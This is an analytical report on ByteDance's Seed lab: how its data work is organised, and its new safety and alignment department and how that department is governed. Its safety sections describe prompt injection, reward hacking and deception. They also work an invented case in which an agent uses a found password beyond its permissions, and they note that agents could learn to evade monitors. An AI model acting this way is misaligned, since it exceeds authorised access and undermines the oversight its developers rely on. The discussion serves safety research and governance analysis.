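However, putting researchers in charge doesn't guarantee speed. After joining Seed in 2025, Wu interviewed more than 100 core researchers individually and found that their groups cooperated poorly, according to Leiphone, citing LatePost. Some teams met only once every three months. Wu introduced monthly reports, had core teams talk about every two weeks, and pushed the groups to share data and code. Later that year, the training of a new Doubao model became unstable, and several teams spent about three months adjusting its architecture, training data and other parts. Leiphone doesn't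 say how much of the delay came from data, but a research organisation of about 1,000 people evidently has slow handovers too. The case for researchers depends on the same few people finding the fault and designing the data, and putting a scientist in charge of a large department wouldn't automatically achieve that.

### DeepSeek, Tencent and Meta

DeepSeek is Zimubang's main example of researchers doing the work themselves. In leaked meeting minutes, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that half of its core researchers took part in annotation, and that solving AI at this stage depended on labelling data. This evidence is second-hand, and "took part" could mean anything from an hour a week to most of a job. If the account is right, the people at DeepSeek who find a fault in a model also design the next data, train on it and see the result.

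That arrangement suits small amounts of difficult data, but it would not suit Seedance, which has about a dozen core algorithm engineers and more than 1,000 evaluators. At the same speed, 12 engineers would need about 83 days to grade what 1,000 evaluators grade in one day.

Tencent is a less clear example than Zimubang suggests. In December 2025, it set up a separate AI Data department to build the data and evaluation systems for its large models, according to Li Wenyao (李) in *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*. At the same time, it hired Yao from OpenAI to lead its language models and training infrastructure. In October 2026, China Fund News (中国基金报) listed Yao's positions in *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职* without including AI Data. Tencent therefore also seems, at least formally, to have kept data separate from its chief scientist's role.

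Yao's control over the models grew. In March 2026, Tencent broke up its ten-year-old AI Lab and moved some of the staff to Yao's team, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). On 23 July, it merged its language and multimodal departments under Yao, whose responsibilities now ranged from text to video and 3D generation, according to National Business Daily. Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026) linked the merger to growing competition in multimodal AI, where Tencent had yet to stand out. None of these reports describes a transfer of the AI Data department to Yao.

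A chief scientist can apparently reshape a company's data without formally running the department that produces it, as Yao did at Tencent. Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, admitted that much of the company's earlier training data was not high quality and said that Yao did a lot of work early on, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Yao described "massive changes" to the data and to the tests for judging models.

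Tencent's experience suggests that product staff should be involved too, alongside managers or researchers. Tong said that product and model teams have to agree on how finely to label data and what counts as a good answer. If the tests reward something different from what the product team wants, the product becomes unpredictable. Yao sent some of his strongest post-training staff to help with Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, and said many engineers didn't understand why. He thought it built the trust needed for later cooperation. Wang's product background could be useful at ByteDance for the same reason.

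Tencent released its Hy3 model in July and named better and more varied post-training data as an important source of further improvement. National Business Daily reported that use of Hy3 a week later was more than 68 times that of its predecessor. But Tencent had also rebuilt its training infrastructure, and people may use a model more because it appears in more products, so the figures don't show how much Yao's data work contributed.

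Meta instead bought into a supplier, paying about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, according to Zimubang. The deal is good evidence that Meta wanted a large, dependable source of data. But researchers could direct a supplier's work as easily as managers could, so we can infer little from the deal about which group should decide what data to make.

### The data work that stayed in Seed

ByteDance's own reorganisation of Seed is more informative than these comparisons. Zimubang published its article before the press reported that Seed had created Pretrain Data, its own department for pretraining data. DoNews reported four new Seed departments on 19 August, and TechNode did so a day later. An undated account on Webull says Seed finished the changes "last week". If that phrase comes from the first reports, Seed finished between 10 and 16 August, the same week that 36Kr revealed AI Data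 and Safety.

The four departments divide the work as follows, according to ITBear, a Chinese technology site. All four heads report to Wu.

| Department | Head | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Data for the Omni model and for pretraining a very large model |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Reinforcement learning to raise models' general ability |
| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Post-training for office tasks and agents |
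| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Post-training for consumer chatbots |

ByteDance seems to have accepted at least part of the researchers' case, since it kept its pretraining data staff in Seed. The reports show that the research organisation kept control of this data, but they don't give Li's background, so it's unclear whether a scientist runs it.

The change also moved some data staff further from individual model teams. People who had prepared speech data within the speech group, for example, now belonged to a shared data department. ByteDance centralised data teams inside Seed at about the same time as it centralised others outside it. Both mergers favour specialisation over keeping each data team next to the researchers it serves.

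No published account explains how Pretrain Data and AI Data and Safety divide their work. Their responsibilities overlap, since Cheng says Wang's department serves all of ByteDance's foundation models, including the two that Li's staff supply. Most plausibly, Li's staff decide what goes into pretraining, and Wang's staff buy material that Seed can't collect itself.

Post-training probably depends more on Wang's department than pretraining does, because it uses more annotation and expert work, and the reports mention no post-training equivalent of Pretrain Data. Many of the requests would still come from researchers. Qin, for example, worked on agents that operate computers before taking over Product Posttrain-Work.

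The reporting lines could make disagreements slow to settle. Suppose Li wants to renew an expensive licence for scientific text and Wang wants to spend the money on annotators. Li answers to Wu, who has no reported authority over Wang. The chief executive, Liang Rubo, is the lowest-ranking person known to oversee both departments. Wu and Wang would presumably resolve most such disputes themselves, but no source describes a procedure for this.

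In November, ByteDance moved its model-access engineers into Seed. Those engineers run finished models for customers, so the move has little bearing on who should run training data. It is at most a loose parallel, because it placed technical work in Seed while sales and customer delivery, according to DoNews, stayed with the cloud business, Volcano Engine.

Under the November change, though, the engineers' leader, Wu Di, reports mainly to Xiang Liang in Seed and secondarily to Volcano Engine's Tan Dai. ByteDance could likewise give senior data staff two managers, one in Wang's department and one in a model team. Seedance already does something similar, with one person working full time between its algorithm engineers and its data staff.

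### What would settle the question

ByteDance could compare the two approaches by measuring how long each takes to turn a detected fault into usable data, and how much that data improves a model. The time should be measured from when someone records the fault to when approved data enters a training run. Measuring the improvement would require paired training runs like those Seed used to check its code filter, with test questions that the data staff haven't seen.

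Speed, price and accuracy can pull in different directions. A simple formula puts them together:

V = p × G × (1 − t/26) / c

V is the expected improvement per million dollars, and p is the chance that the dataset addresses the real fault. G is the gain in test points if a suitable dataset arrives at once, t is the delay in weeks, and c is the cost in millions of dollars. The bracketed term assumes the data loses value at a steady rate and is worthless after 26 weeks, which is harsher than 36Kr's warning about six months.

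This example uses a fault worth 5 points and invented figures for everything else. A central department delivers in 10 weeks for $400,000 and has a 60% chance of ordering the right data. A research team buying for itself delivers in 4 weeks for $600,000 and has an 80% chance. The central department's expected gain is about 4.6 points per million dollars, and the research team's is about 5.6. If researchers write the central department's orders and raise its chance to 80% without adding delay or cost, its expected gain rises to about 6.2 points per million dollars. With these numbers, it is best for researchers to specify the data and managers to buy it.

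Different figures could reverse that result. Waiting for researchers to write and check orders might add weeks. Unless c includes the cost of their time, DeepSeek's reported method will look cheaper than it is. The answer may also depend on the type of data. A manager can organise a thousand people to grade video clips, but perhaps only a few specialists can tell whether a hard mathematics problem is worth adding.

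ByteDance requires its data projects to calculate their returns, so it may already have some of these measurements, but it hasn't published them. Model performance is a poor substitute because Seedance 2.0 led its field while ByteDance's language models trailed their rivals, and Fu's team was buying data for Seed throughout that period.

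## Whether model safety belongs in this department or inside Seed

Two months after the news of AI Data and Safety, Seed set up its own safety department, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. On 13 October 2026, The Paper reported an internal email announcing the department, and DoNews relayed the details the same day. Yan Lin (严林) would lead the department and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team would move into it.

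"Chat team" probably means Product Posttrain-Chat, which Seed had set up that summer. In *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), an analysis for the financial-news site Wallstreetcn, Zheng (郑) noted that ByteDance hadn't said how many people came from each team or how they would divide the work.

A day later, Seed confirmed the alignment department's existence in a recruitment post on its WeChat account. Phoenix's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) reports that Seed was looking for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose. The alignment department is therefore better documented than AI Data and Safety, whose rank ByteDance has never confirmed.

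Seed promised the department computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne. It gave no figures, and "comparable" could mean per researcher or in total. The promise probably matters more than the ten posts. ByteDance's advertisement for an alignment researcher in the United States lists a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000. Even at the maximum, base pay for all ten posts would total less than $6 million a year.

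### What the alignment department does

The "preparedness" in the department's name means getting ready for risks that may appear as models become more capable.

The work starts with a specification of how models should behave and a system for testing whether they do. Researchers then look for better ways to teach safe behaviour at each stage of training, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They also plan to have models attack and defend against one another automatically, so that testing can continue without a person inventing every attack. Phoenix also lists work on monitoring and blocking unforeseen risks and tracing their causes.

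Much of this work concerns agents. In June, Seed released Seed2.1, a model that can handle files, call software tools, and write and run code over many steps. Zheng explains that the risks grow with the permissions a user gives such a model. It might misunderstand the user, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, document or email (prompt injection). The department's tasks include keeping agents in line with human intentions and within authorised limits, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026).

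ByteDance wants the researchers to train agents to check whether they have permission, recognise risks and stop when necessary. It also wants them to reduce deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers intended.

The following invented case shows why this training depends on good monitoring. An agent earns 1 point for finishing a task. It succeeds 70% of the time if it opens only the files it has permission to use, and 95% of the time if it also uses a password it happens to find. Training will therefore push it towards using the password. To prevent this, researchers subtract a penalty, P, whenever a monitor flags the agent's actions. The monitor catches a share d of the runs in which the agent uses the password, and wrongly flags a share f of the permitted runs. Staying within the limits earns more on average only if:

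0.70 − fP > 0.95 − dP, which means P > 0.25 / (d − f)

If the monitor catches 50% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted runs, the penalty must exceed about 0.56 points. If it catches only 10%, the penalty must exceed 5 points. False alarms would then lower a well-behaved agent's score by at least 0.25 points per run on average, so it would score better by doing nothing on any task where its chance of success was below 25%. ByteDance asks for safety training that doesn't sacrifice "useful autonomy", which is much harder with a poor monitor.

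The agent might also learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the forbidden action, so ByteDance wants researchers to measure how well monitors resist evasion, how effective they are and what they cost. The monitors would examine an agent's inputs and outputs, its record of actions, its written reasoning and the numbers inside the model.

The department also prepares for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its researchers are to work with specialists to test models for dangerous abilities in these fields and in cybersecurity, consider how people might misuse those abilities, and build safeguards.

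This requires a different kind of test from the one Tong and colleagues published for Doubao models, which counted harmful answers. An answer about a toxin can break a content rule and still be useless to an attacker if it only repeats a textbook or leaves out the difficult step. Specialists have to judge whether the model gives people help they could not easily find elsewhere, particularly with the steps where amateurs usually fail.

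Seed's stated reason for investing in this work is partly commercial. It says safety and alignment will determine whether people can use its models on a large scale. Zheng makes the same case, arguing that a person who lets a model write text may not let it handle files or enter a company's internal systems, and that business customers want clear permissions and records of what an agent did.

Chinese regulators want similar things. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidance that gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to make the final decision themselves. It also bars agents from acting beyond their authorisation. Zheng sees an overlap between the guidance and the department's work but doesn't think regulation alone explains why Seed created the department.

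### Whether it is the first of its kind in China

The Paper reported that Seed was the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Other outlets repeated the claim, but it seems to come from ByteDance. Securities Times (证券时报) attributes it to the company in *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*, while DoNews introduces it with "据了解" ("it is understood").

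The claim is based on the argument that Chinese model teams had mostly left safety and alignment to their companies' general safety and compliance systems. None of these reports compares how DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot organise this work.

Chinese researchers were studying the same risks earlier. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) is version 1.5 of a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. It covers five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and persuasion. The report shows that Seed was not the first Chinese laboratory to take frontier risks seriously. It doesn't refute ByteDance's narrower claim, because it doesn't prove that Shanghai AI Laboratory had a separate department for this work.

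Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Securities Times that ByteDance had turned safety and alignment from a subsidiary function into an independent core department. The change raised the work's rank, but the work itself was not new, because Seed already had a Responsible AI team. ByteDance may well be the first large Chinese AI company to give this work its own department inside its model laboratory. AsiaOne makes the weaker claim that the announcement was "a rare public disclosure" by a major Chinese developer.

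### How its tasks compare with those of AI Data and Safety

The table compares the alignment department's announced work with the tasks in ByteDance's advertisement for a safety analyst in AI Data and Safety.

| Task | Alignment department | AI Data and Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for models | Behaviour specifications and safety guidelines | Safety policy and guidelines for evaluators |
| Safety evaluation | An evaluation system, including tests for dangerous abilities | Tests of language, vision-language, audio and multimodal models |
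| Red teaming | Automated attacks, including attacks by other models | Exercises based on real-world situations |
| Safety training | New methods for every training stage, especially for agents | Safety training and synthetic examples |
| CBRN and cyber risks | Assessment and safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring | Tools that watch agents and can block their actions | Mentioned only in general terms |

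ByteDance has not publicly explained how the two departments divide safety evaluation and safety training, although it assigns both tasks to both departments. The October reports name only teams within Seed as sources of staff and don't mention AI Data and Safety, so ByteDance probably didn't move the safety analysts.

The job requirements for alignment researchers include machine learning experience and the ability to build and debug experiments, whereas technical skills are optional for the analysts. This suggests the work could be divided, with the researchers developing training methods and the analysts writing guidelines, organising graders and producing many examples.

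The two groups' work must overlap, though, because ByteDance also wants alignment researchers to design training data and the analysts to propose new ways of testing models. The analyst's job is in Singapore, and none of Seed's ten posts are there.

Some duplication in testing is useful. If two teams each miss 20% of a model's faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the faults. If they use the same questions and the same grading guide, they could both miss the same 20%. ByteDance would therefore gain more if the two teams chose their own tests than if they shared one set.

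Duplicate rules are a bigger problem. Suppose Seed's specification allows a model to explain a known software flaw to a student, but the analysts' guidelines require annotators to mark that answer as unsafe. The model would then receive contradictory training. ByteDance hasn't said who decides which document takes precedence.

ByteDance's trust and safety organisation also does some of the same work. TikTok's job advertisement for a generative-AI safety product manager describes three shared systems. BEATS evaluates and labels content, Excalibur moderates it, and ByteRadar monitors products after launch. The manager would also create safety filters and "data cleaning pipelines" for foundation models. So staff in at least three organisations may be deciding what counts as unsafe material for a ByteDance model.

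### The case for safety staff inside Seed

Safety researchers inside Seed can change a model during training. In the invented case of the stray password, they could see that the agent was using it, then correct the reward or improve the monitor. A tester in another department might not see the problem until the model was finished. The tester could then order thousands of examples of agents leaving passwords alone, which might fix that model, but the next one would learn the same habit if Seed kept the same reward.

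Later training can also undo a fix. One team might teach an agent to stop when it lacks permission, and another might then weaken that habit by training the agent to finish more office tasks. ByteDance wants safe behaviour to carry over to new tasks and survive further training. Checking this requires tests after each training stage, which is easier for people who work with the training teams every day.

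Safety researchers also need access to more than a model's final answers, such as its internal numbers and unfinished versions. AI Data and Safety could get this access only with Seed's cooperation. Zheng suggests that ByteDance brought the Responsible AI and Chat staff together to shorten the path between testing, training and launch.

The weakness of this arrangement is that Yan reports to Wu, who is also responsible for making Seed's models competitive. Suppose that a week before launch, testers find that an agent sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Yan would have to persuade Wu to accept a delay or go over Wu's head to Liang Rubo, the chief executive. As head of Seed, Wu probably also has a lot of influence over the department's budget and staffing. A determined safety leader could still secure a delay, but the outcome would depend heavily on whether Wu took the risk seriously.

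### The case for a department of equal rank

A safety team outside Seed doesn't need Wu's approval to report bad news. If AI Data and Safety has the same rank as Seed, as Cheng reported, Wang Yinglei should be able to disagree with Wu as an equal and perhaps take a dispute directly to Liang.

However, a department can have equal rank and still depend on the people whose work it tests. Seed is the largest known customer for AI Data and Safety's data. If Wang repeatedly delayed Seed's releases, Wu's researchers might take more of their data work elsewhere, as they already have their own department for pretraining data.

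The department would also be testing models trained partly on its own data. If a model gave dangerous medical advice because annotators had approved bad examples, a thorough investigation would embarrass the department that ran it. A separate testing unit would avoid this conflict, though it would know less about how the data was made.

Moving safety staff out of Seed makes them less dependent on Wu, but the analysts' results would then have to pass through managers who also have to handle suppliers, deadlines and data budgets.

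### Who can delay or stop a release

ByteDance has not said that either the alignment department or AI Data and Safety can stop a release. Zheng wrote that public information didn't show whether the alignment department would take part in release reviews, or whether it could demand more tests or suspend a feature. In its advertisement, ByteDance says only that the researchers' evidence should "guide development and deployment decisions".

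The closest thing to a release check is in the trust and safety organisation. A product policy manager there assesses the risks of new products and features before and after launch and helps with "launch-readiness and policy sign-off", according to ByteDance's job advertisement. "Sign-off" suggests that at least some launches need approval, but ByteDance doesn't say who gives it or whether a refusal would block the launch.

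This process also applies to products and features, so it would presumably cover a new tool in a chatbot. It may not cover a new Seed model that ByteDance offers only to outside developers. That gap would matter because developers can connect a model to tools and data that ByteDance's own product teams never tested.

Liang can presumably stop any release, and Wu can probably hold back a Seed model. Neither safety department needs a formal veto if those managers listen to it, but a veto, or at least a guaranteed hearing before release, would matter most when they didn't want to.

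Neither group is known to be able to block a launch, which weakens the case for AI Data and Safety more than the case for Seed. Researchers inside Seed can make a model safer by changing its training, even if they have no say over the launch date. Outside testers' main advantage is that they can object more freely, which matters much less if Seed can ignore them. On the public evidence, safety training belongs in Seed. Final testing would be better outside it, but only if Seed had to wait for the results before launching.

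Google DeepMind has published much more but has a similar problem. It updated its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use of models. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the company's executives. The institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

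Zheng offers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example Seed could follow. The policy sets out the safeguards a model should have at each level of capability. A similar rule would help someone in Yan's position, who could show that a model had crossed a set threshold instead of having to convince Wu from scratch that the risk was serious. Yan would still not be fully independent, because ByteDance could change the thresholds it had set.

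### Public commitments and outside checks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with the most serious risks of its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its 65 criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

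*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older overview by the evaluation organisation METR, lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. ByteDance is not among them, and none of the October reports on the alignment department mentions a ByteDance framework.

ByteDance's clearest public commitments on frontier risks are therefore the ones Seed made in October. Seed promised long-term investment, substantial computing power, independent testing, and more open cooperation with outside researchers and evaluators. It didn't name an evaluator, set a date, or specify a result that would delay a model.

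Zheng argues that Seed now needs to describe its safety mechanisms more than it needs to publish further principles. To check whether Seed has kept its promises, outsiders would need to know which models and products the safety evaluations cover, how third-party tests fit into the release process, and what happens when a test finds a dangerous ability.

Independent assessments of ByteDance's safety governance are scarce. The Future of Life Institute left the company out of its November 2025 comparison of tests for dangerous abilities, and the October coverage includes no grade from any safety index. Chinese academic groups have tested how Doubao models behave, but those tests reveal little about who at ByteDance would act on a bad result.

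Those groups also tested models that had already been released, so their findings could help users or improve a later version but could not prevent the release. Seed's promise of independent testing would be most useful if evaluators received a model before launch and had enough time to test it. Seed would also have to agree in advance to wait for their results and to let them publish any serious problems they found.
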